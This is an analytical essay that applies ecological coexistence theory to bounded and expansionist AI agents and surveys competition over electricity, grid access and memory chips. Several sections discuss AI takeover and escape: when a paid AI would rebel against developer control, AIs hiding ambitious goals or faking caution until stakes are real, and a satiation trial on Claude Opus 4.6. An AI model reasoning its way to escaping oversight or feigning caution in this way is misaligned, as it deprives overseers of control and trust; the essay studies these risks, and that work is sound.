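# Niche differentiation and the coexistence of bounded and expansionist AI agents

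## The question, and the ecology needed to ask it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and spending money or computing time. Some agents may have bounded goals, which a limited amount of resources will satisfy, while others may have expansionist goals, for which more is always better. Whether bounded agents can coexist with expansionist ones is a question about competition. Ecologists have studied how species compete for food and space for about a century, and their concepts partly apply to software.

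There are roughly two views of the outcome. One is that agents that keep growing will displace those that stop, because they put their gains into further growth and eventually need the power, land or money that the others live on. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has made a similar argument based on natural selection. The other view is that agents with limited wants can live on resources that the growers do not need or do not reach. *What Does an ASI Political Ecology Mean for Human Survival?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a version of this in which humans are the ones with limited wants. Many species of plankton live in the same water on a few resources, and perhaps people could live in the same way among many artificial superintelligences (systems far more capable than any human). The post offers this only as a question, and plankton are an awkward example to rely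 on.

### Two kinds of agent, and what a population of them is

A bounded agent has goals it can meet with limited resources, after which it has little or no reason to acquire more. An agent that keeps one town's water records in order, for example, gains nothing from a second data centre. An expansionist agent keeps acquiring resources or copying itself, with no level at which it stops. An agent told to make a fund as large as possible, with no end date, might be one. The terms describe how much an agent seeks, not how it behaves, so an expansionist agent could be scrupulously law-abiding and a bounded one could do a great deal of harm to get the small amount it needs.

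Ecology studies populations, so we need to define a population of AI agents. A trained model is a file of numbers that does nothing until someone loads it onto chips and runs it. Each running copy is an instance, and the population of a type of agent is the set of its instances running at a given time. Chips, electricity and money sustain this population much as food sustains animals. It grows when a company, a customer or an agent with its own budget starts and pays for another instance. It shrinks when the money runs out, hardware fails, or an operator switches instances off or replaces them with a newer model. One instance may use a thousand times the computing power of another, so the power or computing time a type uses is usually a better measure of its size than the number of instances.

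### Gause's tubes

In ecology, competition begins with a rivalrous resource, one that a user makes unavailable to others by using it. A megawatt-hour or a plot of land is rivalrous, unlike a published theorem. The Russian biologist G. F. Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), tried to determine by experiment what happens when two types live on the same rivalrous resource and on nothing else.

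He worked with two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria: *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia*. He kept them in small tubes of salt solution and fed them one species of bacterium, which he grew elsewhere and added in a fixed dose. The bacteria could not multiply in the solution, so the dose was the only food. Each day he spun the tubes in a centrifuge until the *Paramecium* sank, and replaced the old liquid with fresh. He also removed a tenth of the culture daily, counted the individuals in it and destroyed the sample. Because an individual *P. aurelia* had about 0.4 times the volume of a *P. caudatum*, he compared the species by total volume rather than by number of individuals.

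Each species, grown alone in a tube, multiplied until food ran short and then levelled off. On the leanest diet, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. With twice the food, the levels roughly doubled to 195 and 137, which confirmed that food was the limit. When the two species were grown together, both increased at first because some food was still uneaten. *P. caudatum* initially did slightly better with the other species than alone. By the fifth day, *P. aurelia* had reached about 65 units and *P. caudatum* about 25, and Gause calculated from their food needs that they were now consuming all the available food. From then on, *P. caudatum* declined and eventually disappeared.

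A claim that one type of agent will displace another needs a mechanism like the one Gause gave for the second phase. His daily sample removed a tenth of each species, which freed a little food. If both species had recovered at the same rate, their proportions would have stayed the same. But *P. aurelia* multiplied faster (its coefficient of increase was 1.12, against 0.79 for *P. caudatum*), so it replaced its own losses and also took some of the food that *P. caudatum* had been eating. Repeated daily, this eliminated *P. caudatum*. The process required a full tube and steady losses that both species had to replace. A type of agent that rarely loses an instance, say because its owner keeps paying the bills whatever happens, would give a faster competitor few chances to displace it this way, though the competitor might still outbid the owner for electricity.

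*P. aurelia*'s advantage depended on the conditions. The bacterium in these tubes gave off waste that held *P. caudatum* back. In later experiments without that bacterium, Gause and two colleagues found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster but *P. aurelia* tolerated accumulated waste better, so the likely winner depended on which trait mattered more. A species should therefore be called the stronger competitor only under stated conditions, and the same caution applies to agents.

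In work that Gause published in 1935, *P. caudatum* did persist alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*. Their coexistence is much better established than the reason for it. The usual explanation is diet. In the textbook version, Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, *P. bursaria* ate mostly yeast cells, whereas the other two species lived largely on bacteria floating in the liquid. But diet may not be the whole explanation, because *P. bursaria* carries green algae inside its cell and, according to *Ingredients for protist coexistence*, may also release substances that harm its competitors. Pritchard, Porter and Montagnes (2016), in *Did Gause Have a Yeast Infection?*, cast doubt on yeast as a food for *Paramecium*: *P. aurelia* could not grow on it in their tests, and bacteria had contaminated Gause's own cultures of *Paramecium* and yeast. They did not test *P. bursaria*,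 so the dietary explanation may still hold.

### What counts as the same niche

A niche is the set of resources and conditions that a type depends on, together with its effect on them. Gause took an example from the field notes of a colleague, A. N. Formosov, who watched four similar species of tern nesting in one colony on an island in the Black Sea. The birds drove off hawks together, but their diets hardly overlapped, a separation called niche differentiation. One species fished the open sea, one hunted locusts and lizards on the steppe, and the other two fished near the shore, the smaller in swampy shallows and the larger a little further out.

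Competitive exclusion is the loss of one type because another takes the resource that limits both. The competitive exclusion principle generalises this into a limit on the number of species that can coexist. As Johnson and Hastings (2022) state it in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*, there can be no more species than resources for them to divide. Gause's tubes had one food, or in his words "but a single niche", and one species remained.

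The principle is harder to test outside the test tube. If two species persist together, a defender can always say that their niches must have differed, and if one vanishes, that their niches must have been the same. Unless someone specifies the niches beforehand, no observation could count against the principle. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, the ecologist G. E. Hutchinson (1961) illustrated the difficulty with the floating algae of lakes and seas. Dozens of species live together in open water, although the principle implies that only one should remain. The species need much the same things (light, carbon dioxide, nitrogen, phosphorus, some trace elements), the water is too well stirred to offer many separate places to live, and nutrients are so scarce in summer that competition ought to be fierce.

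The principle follows mathematically from its assumptions, and Hutchinson, who called it "in a certain sense tautological", did not conclude that it was false. Where its prediction fails, one of the assumptions must also fail, and the useful work is finding out which. He suspected the assumption of equilibrium. The outcome depends on how long one species would take to replace another under constant conditions, compared with how long the seasons take to change those conditions appreciably. If replacement is much faster, exclusion runs to completion, as it does in a laboratory. If the two times are about equal, the advantage keeps passing from species to species before any of them has excluded the others. If replacement is much slower, exclusion still occurs, and the survivor has to cope with the whole range of conditions. Plankton, with generations of days or weeks, fall into the middle case.

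The pace of exclusion among AI agents probably depends on how fast people can build chips and power supplies, which takes months or years. A new instance can start in minutes, but it needs both to run. Exclusion is therefore likely to be slower than it is among fast-breeding organisms.

Hutchinson saw a problem with his own answer. Species that survive only because conditions keep shifting should occasionally die out by chance, yet sediments show the same dominant algae in the same pond for centuries or longer. He allowed that coexistence might also depend on a predator that holds back one competitor, a species that lives on vitamins another produces in excess, or lake algae that spend part of their lives on the bottom. Later theorists showed that fluctuating conditions can in principle support any number of species. Johnson and Hastings think this resolves the paradox but leaves open how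 the species in an actual lake coexist. Sidik reports in *Why Are There So Many Kinds of Phytoplankton?*, for *Hakai Magazine*, that some researchers now suspect the algae are too thinly spread to compete at all.

The plankton example shows only that a list of shared resources is not enough to tell whether modest agents will be safe among expansionist ones. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the general form of the theory, a limiting factor can be anything with an independent effect on growth, including predators and the layout of space, and that such factors are hard to identify in practice. For agents, a regulator that caps one type's power use could be a limiting factor. Anyone who claims that bounded agents "have their own niche" needs to explain which resource or condition sets them apart and why the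 expansionists will leave it alone.

### Survival, level and share

Two types coexist stably if both persist and each recovers after falling to small numbers. They can be present together without meeting this standard. *P. caudatum* was alive on the fifth day and had been growing until then, so an observer who stopped there would have reported two flourishing species. Ecologists therefore use the invasion test, which checks whether a type can grow when it is rare and the other is established.

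Ecologists use "coexistence" in a weak sense, so even a well-founded finding of it leaves much open. Clark and colleagues define it as the ability of species to keep positive abundances over a stated area and period. A species reduced to a thousandth of its former numbers still qualifies. People who worry about expansionist agents usually care about more than that, so it helps to ask separately whether the bounded type survives, whether it keeps what it had, and whether it keeps its share of the total. The table illustrates these questions with invented numbers, in which bounded agents begin with 40 of 100 megawatts.

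| Later total | Bounded agents' use | Survives? | Keeps its level? | Keeps its share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 40 MW | yes | yes | no (4%) |
| 1,000 MW | 10 MW | yes | no | no (1%) |
| 50 MW | 20 MW | yes | no | yes (40%) |
| 100 MW | 0 MW | no | no | no |

In the first row, the expansionists have taken 96 per cent of the total, but the bounded agents have lost nothing. Showing that the expansionists' share will approach 100 per cent therefore does not show that anyone else will go short. In the second row, the bounded agents have lost three quarters of what they lived on, but it would still be correct to call this "coexistence" because they survive.

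### The order of the checks

The early checks establish whether the two kinds compete at all, so a mistake there spoils whatever comes after.

1. Describe the agents. An agent with a modest task may still have reason to acquire without limit, for instance to make sure that the task never fails.
2. List the resources that both kinds use up.
3. Test whether each kind can grow when it is rare and the other is established.
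4. Compare minimum needs. Where one resource limits both kinds, the kind that can get by on less of it has the advantage.
5. Look at unclaimed resources, and ask whether expansionists would move to them and leave occupied ground alone.
6. Cost the defence. A bounded agent that must guard its holdings may need far more than its goals alone require.
7. Separate share from loss, as in the table.
8. Ask about dependence: what the expansionists need from humans or from bounded agents, and for how long.
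9. Check the assumptions. A *Paramecium* cannot rewrite itself into another species or copy itself a million times in an afternoon, and ecologists built their tests for organisms like that.

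## Describing the agents: what counts as bounded and as expansionist

People call an AI agent bounded for at least four reasons. It may have wants that a finite amount of resources can satisfy. It may have a short time horizon, so that nothing after the end of the task affects its choices. It may exist in limited numbers, because it does not copy itself or because an operator caps the number of instances. Or it may need little power and money to run. An agent can have any of these properties without the others, but only wants that can be satisfied give it a reason to decline resources that are still available.

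An agent's time horizon can vary separately from its appetite for resources. A trading agent that only wants as much money as possible by midnight will not plan a power station, but it will take anything it can turn into money by then. There is some evidence of this separation in real models. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four language models to be cautious with money and other resources. When they questioned the models afterwards, all four had a stronger preference for short-term reward, but their inclination to seek wealth had barely changed. The models were answering written questions with nothing at stake, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do.

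A type of agent limited to one instance can still consume more and more, since that instance can keep buying computing power. Total consumption can also grow large when each instance is limited. If a million customers each start an agent that stops acquiring power at one kilowatt, the type uses a gigawatt. An agent that is cheap to run may still be expansionist, because a program that fits on a laptop may spend everything it earns on more laptops. A satiable agent may have an enormous limit, such as the output of a whole star.

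### What an agent would give for twice as much

A utility function makes these differences exact. It assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average, weighted by probability. Let *w* be the resources an agent holds, in any unit. The functions and figures below are invented for illustration.

A linear agent has u(w) = w, so the thousandth unit is worth as much to it as the first. A satiable agent with a limit of 100 has u(w) = min(w, 100), which rises to 100 and then stays flat. Between them are agents with diminishing returns, for which each extra unit adds less than the one before. Their utility may have no ceiling, as with u(w) = √w, or it may level off, as with u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), which approaches 1 without reaching it.

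Suppose each agent holds 100 units and someone offers to double that for a fee. The satiable agent would give up nothing. The other three would each give up as much as 100 units, the entire gain, because any smaller fee leaves them better off. The linear agent therefore can't be distinguished from the more cautious ones by the largest fee it would accept, only by the largest risk. If a gamble either doubles an agent's holdings or wipes them out, the largest chance of ruin the agent will accept is 1 − u(w)/u(2w).

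| Agent | Utility | Ruin risk accepted at 100 units | Ruin risk accepted at 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable | min(w, 100) | none | none |
| Diminishing, with a ceiling | 1 − e^(−0.01w) | 27% | 0.005% |
| Diminishing, no ceiling | √w | 29% | 29% |
| Linear | w | 50% | 50% |

Diminishing returns are therefore not enough to make an agent bounded. The square-root agent is more careful than the linear one, but it doesn't become more careful as it grows, so it is expansionist. The agent with a ceiling always has some use for another unit, but at 1,000 units it would accept only about a 1-in-22,000 chance of ruin to double its holdings, so it is bounded for most practical purposes.

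A satiable agent that is still far below its limit behaves like a linear one. With 20 units and a limit of 100, it too would accept a 50% chance of ruin to double what it has. An observer who sees an agent grow while it has few resources therefore learns little about whether it will stop.

### One want left over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a capable AI could be satiable. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that one preference that is never satisfied is enough to make the whole agent insatiable. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen don't stockpile it. The same people may want to keep improving the world for as long as they see easy ways to do it, which makes their preferences as a whole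 insatiable. Similarly, an AI might meet nearly all its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant and still prefer that the rest of the universe's resources go to its one remaining goal.

The more goals an agent has, the more likely it is that at least one of them has no limit. If each of 20 goals independently had a 90% chance of having a limit (an invented figure), the chance that all 20 had one would be only 12%.

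A goal can also be satiable in principle even though the agent can never be certain it has achieved it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to paint a particular car red. It could always spend a little more energy making sure that the car was red and, if it also wanted the car to stay red, defending it.

This seems right as a claim about what the agent would prefer if getting more had no downside. But the agent will act on that preference only if it outweighs the downsides and risks of acting. Suppose the satiable agent above also has a small want with no limit, so that u(w) = min(w, 100) + 0.001w. If it had 100 units, it would accept up to about a 0.1% chance of ruin to double them, and up to about a 91% chance of ruin to try for a million. So a small unlimited want is nearly harmless when the possible gains are modest, but it dominates the agent's choices when they are vast.

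That result depends on the leftover want being linear. The wish for certainty is different, because a probability cannot exceed 1. An agent that is 99.9% sure its car is red can gain at most another 0.1 percentage points, even if it uses the whole universe to check. It should refuse any plan with more than about a 0.1% chance of leaving it without a red car. So the certainty argument applies only to an agent that can take more resources at almost no risk to what it values. Even a weak agent can meet this condition if the worst outcome of trying is that someone switches it off and the car stays red.

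Yudkowsky and Soares write about superintelligence, for which the effort and risks might well be that small. They say such an AI would give up only a little by leaving humans alone, but it would still need a reason to do so. They compare this with how humans treat chimpanzees. Many people care about chimpanzees, and hardly anyone wishes them harm, but people also want land and wood, and they can take the chimpanzees' habitat without giving up any of their own.

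The philosophical literature on power-seeking has a similar gap between what would help an agent and what the agent will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many writers show only that power would be useful for a wide range of goals, and then assume or argue that agents with those goals will pursue it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea that agents converge on seeking power, but it finds that in many situations an agent's options cannot be ranked by power, and that power-seeking can be predicted more reliably when absolute or near-absolute power is within reach. The leftover-want argument is probably also stronger in that case, where an agent could safely take everything, and weak for an agent with a small budget and many rivals.

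Settling for "good enough" does not entirely remove the pull towards power either. A satisficer, an agent that picks at random among the options that clear some threshold, still leans slightly towards the side with more options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an example with three outcomes, two in one group and one on its own, worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. With a threshold of 3, the satisficer is certain to choose from the pair in two of the six possible orders, and is equally likely to choose the pair or the single outcome in the other four.

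*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the supplement, calls the argument from adding up preferences a simplification. Its underlying claim is that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than "push a little, then stop". Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect that training an AI to be easily satisfied would produce a superficial habit that would not last once the AI became superintelligent. They base this on what they see as a recurring lesson of past research, not on a particular experiment, and it is hard to know how much weight to give it. *Can we just make it lazy?* points out more concretely that an agent averse to effort may find it least tiring to build a harder-working agent to do the job. If the new agent is expansionist, the first agent's boundedness does nothing for coexistence.

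### Paying an agent what it wants

In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Alex Mallen argues that training may accidentally give an AI some wants that developers could easily satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them needlessly turns a cooperative relationship into a hostile one. His main candidate is an AI that wants a high score for its work. Developers could give it a top score and compute the resulting training update without deploying the updated model. Mallen compares this want to hunger, which is unrelated to virtue and compatible with it, but will drive most people to steal if they cannot eat any other way.

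His method for finding out how much is enough relies on the AI's choices:

1. Take a task of the kind the AI will do in real use.
2. Fix a neutral outcome for an AI that gets caught misbehaving, such as no payment or an average score.
3. Choose a satiation level, for example 0.99.
4. Offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a bonus for good work, and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise. Adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent. The offers must be honest, so the developers really pay.
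5. Repeat this on other tasks to learn how the necessary payment varies.

In real use, the AI then gets the payment as long as nobody catches it undermining the developers' control.

The 0.99 is on a scale where the neutral outcome is 0 and the best cheap outcome is 1. An AI that is indifferent at step 4 values its payment at 0.99, so if all its wants are cheap, it can gain at most 0.01 by escaping control. It would try to escape only if it thought its chance of success was higher than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep paying. For example, if it were 90% confident that they would, it would need a chance of success above 89%.

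Mallen tried a rough version on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in two chats. Each time, he pasted in a draft of his article, asked a question about the Stamp Act and the American Revolution, and offered the model a choice between a $50 donation to a charity it chose, plus $5 for a good answer, and a 90% chance of getting the inexpensive thing it wanted most. In the first chat, he mistakenly set up the options so that the donation could never be the worse choice, and the model reluctantly took it. He corrected the mistake in the second chat, and the model declined to choose. Both times, it denied having the kind of preferences he described. A summary of its reasoning in the second chat included "I'm not a reward-seeker", which made Mallen suspect that the model regarded such preferences as unwelcome.

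This trial shows that the procedure can fail at the start if a model will not treat the offer as a choice about its own wants. It does not show whether Claude Opus 4.6 is satiable, because Mallen did not vary the payment to find a point of indifference, and two conversations would have been too few to find one. The procedure is also unsuited to a want that all instances share, such as having the model's weights (the file of numbers that defines it) stored permanently. Developers either store the weights or do not, so they cannot honestly offer a different outcome in each experiment.

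Mallen acknowledges that satiation may fail if an AI hides ambitious goals, because satisfying its other wants would leave the ambitious ones to drive its behavior. In his simplified example, an AI whose motives are 90% easily satisfied and 10% ambitious becomes almost entirely ambitious once the easy ones are satisfied, except that it still has that satisfaction to lose if caught. This is the leftover want again, so Mallen agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about more than their conclusions suggest. Mallen thinks developers could gain a lot from satiation while AIs still doubt that they could take control. He expects that vastly more powerful AIs would remain at high risk of taking control, and notes that weaker ones might rebel too, because they overrate their chances or do not believe developers will satisfy them.

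Satiation might also make an AI lazier. Training it to work hard again could leave it unsatisfied by payments that used to be enough, so an agent's limit is not necessarily fixed.

### Training a ceiling into the agent

If AIs don't already have wants that few resources can satisfy, developers could try to train AIs to have them. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to have roughly the utility function with a ceiling from the table above, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where *w* is now wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. Such an AI might still want something its developers never intended, such as paperclips, but the way it valued resources would make gambling for them unattractive.

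Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and will be left with nothing if it fails. If its utility is linear in resources, developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it loyal. Now suppose instead that its utility from *x* dollars is 1 − e^(−αx), with α = 0.01, and that it sees only a 51% chance of the developers honouring their offer. The expected utility of takeover is at most 0.5, because utility cannot exceed 1. The expected utility of cooperation is 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), so an offer of $394 is enough to make cooperation better. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, that lump sum is equivalent to about 10 cents a day, paid indefinitely. With α ten thousand times smaller, the lump sum rises to about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be a bargain for the work of a very capable AI.

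The calculation works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. If it put the chance of payment at 49%, no sum would be enough, because 0.49 times anything below 1 is less than 0.5. Forethought accepts that an AI sure of winning would rebel, and proposes buying safety research and confessions of misalignment from earlier, less confident AIs.

The total cost also depends on whether instances care about one another. One wage is enough for all of them if each instance values a dollar paid to any copy as much as a dollar paid to itself, but each needs its own wage if it cares only about itself. Forethought recommends paying every instance, to be safe.

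These agents are very reluctant to put money into risky assets. Forethought counts this as a safety advantage because it makes it nearly impossible for them to take over gradually by accumulating wealth. The same reluctance means they would tend to fall behind a rival that invests boldly and survives. Small payments also satisfy them, so an expansionist might try to hire them away. Forethought replies that they care far more about whether an offer is credible than about how large it is. An AI that thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay it $394 would turn down a stranger's promise of the entire universe if it thought the stranger was 50% likely to deliver. This protects the developers only while the AI trusts them more than it trusts whoever makes the competing offer.

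An AI with a very low ceiling may steal even when cooperating could earn it far more. Suppose an AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. At α = 0.01, it cooperates. A far more risk-averse AI would steal, because $10 would already satisfy it and theft would be the surer way to get that much.

To test whether training can produce such agents, Dhoot and colleagues wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character and trained models to behave as if they were always reading it. They then tested the models on altered versions of a standard set of gambles, for instance with the choice buried in a longer piece of work. The best-trained versions of their two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the standard questions. On the two Gemma models, the new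 method did no better than the old ones, and the larger model became too cautious, refusing gambles worth taking under the intended utility function. The bank balances and prizes were imaginary. Nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world to see what it chooses, so the proposal has to rely on caution carrying over from small stakes to enormous ones.

Another objection, from a commenter on Forethought's newsletter, is that if risk-averse AIs rebel only when they are nearly certain to win, the world loses the warning that a failed rebellion would give. The reply was that an AI paid to produce convincing evidence of its own misalignment would have a similar effect without the damage. That is possible, although a government would probably take a failed takeover more seriously than a laboratory's report of a deal. Others in the online discussion doubt that developers who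 cannot reliably give an AI good goals could reliably make it risk-averse. Forethought answers that risk aversion is a broader target and easier to reward accurately, because a formula shows which gamble the AI should have chosen. This seems a fair point about training, but it does not rule out an AI that fakes caution until the stakes are real.

### Classifying an agent

To classify an agent, ask:

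1. **At what level does it stop?** Give a number and a unit, and base it on what the agent does when it already has plenty.
2. **What will it risk for more?** Try prizes of very different sizes, because a small leftover want shows up only with large ones.
3. **Is any of its goals open-ended, or impossible to confirm as achieved?** If so, estimate what acting on that goal would cost the agent.
4. **How far ahead does it plan?** Record this separately from its appetite.
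5. **Who decides how many instances run?** Multiply the limit for one instance by the number that could exist, unless the instances treat their resources as shared.
6. **What does it build or hire?** Its tools and successors may have no limit even if it has one.
7. **What could change these answers?** Retraining might raise the level at which it stops, and growing confidence might make it less cautious.

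An agent's stated goals can be a misleading guide to whether it is bounded or expansionist. A model may deny having any wants, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, because the denial is true, because it has learned that denials are welcome, or because it cannot tell. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that developers could easily train a model to talk like a lazy, contented person without making it lazy or contented. Instructions can also make a bounded agent look expansionist. An agent told to "maximise sales" may work through its list of customers and stop, so the word "maximise" is not enough to classify it as expansionist.

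The other common error is to mistake a frugal expansionist agent for a bounded one. An agent might run on one kilowatt, waste nothing and spend all its earnings on new copies of itself. If its numbers double every week, after 20 weeks the copies together use about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. An inspector who looked at only one copy would see a modest program. The agent's thrift helps it grow fast, because each new copy costs little to start.

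## Listing the resources that both kinds of agent use up

Bounded and expansionist agents compete only over resources that both use up and that are scarce enough to limit them. For each resource, an assessor needs to know whether one agent's use leaves less for others, how fast the supply can grow, and what an agent could use instead. A resource can be rivalrous without causing competition. For example, people outdoors all use up oxygen, but nobody runs short because others are breathing.

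| Resource | Does use leave less for others? | How fast can supply grow? | What could replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | Years for each new power plant | More efficient chips and software, in part |
| Grid connections | Yes, where lines are full | Years | On-site power, or a connection the operator may cut at peak times |
| Chips and memory | Yes | Recently about a sixth a year for memory | Smaller models, older hardware |
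| Land | Yes | Hardly at all | Other sites |
| Water | Yes, within a region | Slowly | Cooling that uses less water and more power |
| Capital | Yes | With savings and profits | An agent's own earnings |
| Human custom and attention | Mostly | With population and incomes | Trade with other agents |
| Room for waste heat | Locally yes, globally only at enormous scale | Not at all for the planet | None on Earth |
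| Software and knowledge | No | A copy takes seconds | Not needed |

Most of the evidence on scarcity comes from data centres, the buildings full of computers where AI models run. The growth of data centres shows which resources are contested and how quickly a shortage can develop. But firms run data centres for paying customers, so this growth is not evidence of how expansionist agents would behave.

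### Electricity and grid connections

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. In 2025 they used 485 TWh. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

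Even three per cent can be enough to compete over, because electricity has to reach a particular place at a particular hour, and a region can run short while the world has plenty. Supply also responds slowly. Tuvel (2026) reports in *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* that a data centre takes two to three years to build and a power plant six to seven. PJM, the wholesale power market for 13 US states and Washington, DC, pays power plants in advance to be available at peak hours. Its July 2026 auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement and secured only 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades, according to Phillips in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*.

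In Texas, large electricity users are competing for grid connections. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* reports that by the summer of 2026 they had asked to connect 474 gigawatts to the state's main grid, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record peak demand is 91 gigawatts. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue, which National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes as an immediate pause on approvals. He also paused environmental permits in September. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that regulators resumed those in November, but the audit was still unfinished on 3 December. By then, Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised her own moratorium, according to KEDT's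 *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

The queue greatly overstates how much power developers will use. The chair of the state's utility commission said in June that much of the load would never arrive (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). Developers may apply in several places for the same project, and a 2025 state law now makes them disclose this. An application uses no electricity, but it can still delay a modest project further back in the queue, so access to the grid may be scarce even where there is enough power.

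Developers can avoid the Texas pause by generating power on site instead of connecting to the grid, though this is expensive. According to the IEA, an on-site gas plant must be 30% to 70% larger than the demand it serves to be reliable, and orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, which has left turbines in short supply too. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centres by 2030.

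Greater efficiency can also substitute for more power. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Total use has still risen, because people use AI more and because video, reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. After a tenfold improvement, a bounded agent with a fixed task would need a tenth of the power, while an expansionist agent would run ten times as many copies.

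### What household bills show about rivalry

A household wants a fairly steady amount of power and has no use for a hundred times as much, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a bounded agent whose neighbours are growing fast. If data centres have raised household electricity bills, bounded users are already paying more because of expansionist users' demand.

The case that data centres have raised bills rests largely on evidence from PJM. In its July 2024 auction, the price of capacity rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day, and Tuvel reports that New Jersey household bills rose by 17% to 20% when the new price took effect in June 2025. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 63% of the price increase to data centres. Hardly any of their new demand was in New Jersey, so being far from it did not protect households there. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland,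 2026) reports that the monitor linked data centres to nearly half of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from PJM's last four auctions. *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions*, in Tom's Guide, points out that this sum is not simply added to household bills. PJM had earlier estimated that rising capacity costs could add 1.5% to 5% to some bills.

Studies that cover more of the country find smaller effects or none. The project that Tuvel describes compared household electricity spending in 22,834 ZIP codes from 2014 to 2024. A nearby data centre added about $2.09 to a typical monthly bill, but the effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors and looked at whole utility territories. Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* summarises a Harvard and University of Pennsylvania working paper, which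 estimates that data centres built between 2020 and 2025 added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to household prices, about 4% of the total rise. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would therefore pay $1.70 more each month.

Growing demand can make power cheaper, because more customers share the cost of the same plants and wires. EPRI's *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026), from the power industry's research institute, finds that unit costs fall as demand grows and finds no evidence that costs shift onto households. A study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory associated growing demand with lower retail prices, though AEI's *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills* concedes that this might not hold in future. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) reports that it already does not hold in the PJM region.

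These findings conflict less than they seem to. Tuvel's data end in 2024, and his models suggest that a new data centre takes four to five years to affect local bills. Comparing ZIP codes also cannot detect a cost that a regional market spreads over all of them. PJM is short of capacity, and according to the IEA, new demand tends to raise prices where supply is tight and may lower them where there is plenty to spare. Competition for electricity can therefore be strong in one region and almost absent in the next, so a claim about it should name the grid.

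The rules for dividing grid costs also matter. Drudge Retort's *Where Rising Energy Costs from AI Data Centers Land Hardest* describes a study of four US grids, which found that households caused just under $3.5 billion of grid spending in 2025 but were billed more than $16 billion. The formulas divide costs by past consumption, and a data centre that has not yet opened has no past consumption. The finding could be true even if EPRI is right about prices, because households can pay more than their share of costs while the cost per unit falls. HEC Paris' *AI data centers amplify grid and energy price risks* reports that in July 2026 the White House expanded a voluntary pledge under which large data centres should fund the generation and grid equipment they need. Such a pledge may spare households the cost of power lines built for others, but in a shortage, electricity used by one customer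 is still unavailable to the rest.

### Chips and memory

Memory chips are probably the clearest case of rivalry at present. AI servers, phones and laptops all need memory, and manufacturers make it from the same limited supply of silicon wafers. The market research firm IDC called the allocation "a zero-sum game" in *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), because a wafer used for an AI processor's memory can't be used for a phone's. The phrase is slightly too strong, since supply grows. IDC expected the supply of the two main kinds of memory to grow by 16% to 17% in 2026. Other buyers get less memory than before only when AI takes more than the increase.

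AI did take more memory. In December 2025, IDC's pessimistic scenario for 2026 was a fall of 5.2% in phone shipments and 8.9% in PC shipments. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that a year later, IDC forecast falls of 14% and 13.9% for 2026, further falls in 2027, and no relief until the second half of 2028. By the time of those later forecasts, AI orders and supply agreements accounted for about half of available memory capacity. IDC (2026) had found in August that memory costs were up by more than 300% in a year. PC shipments fell by more than 20% in the third quarter, according to *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* (Tom's Hardware).

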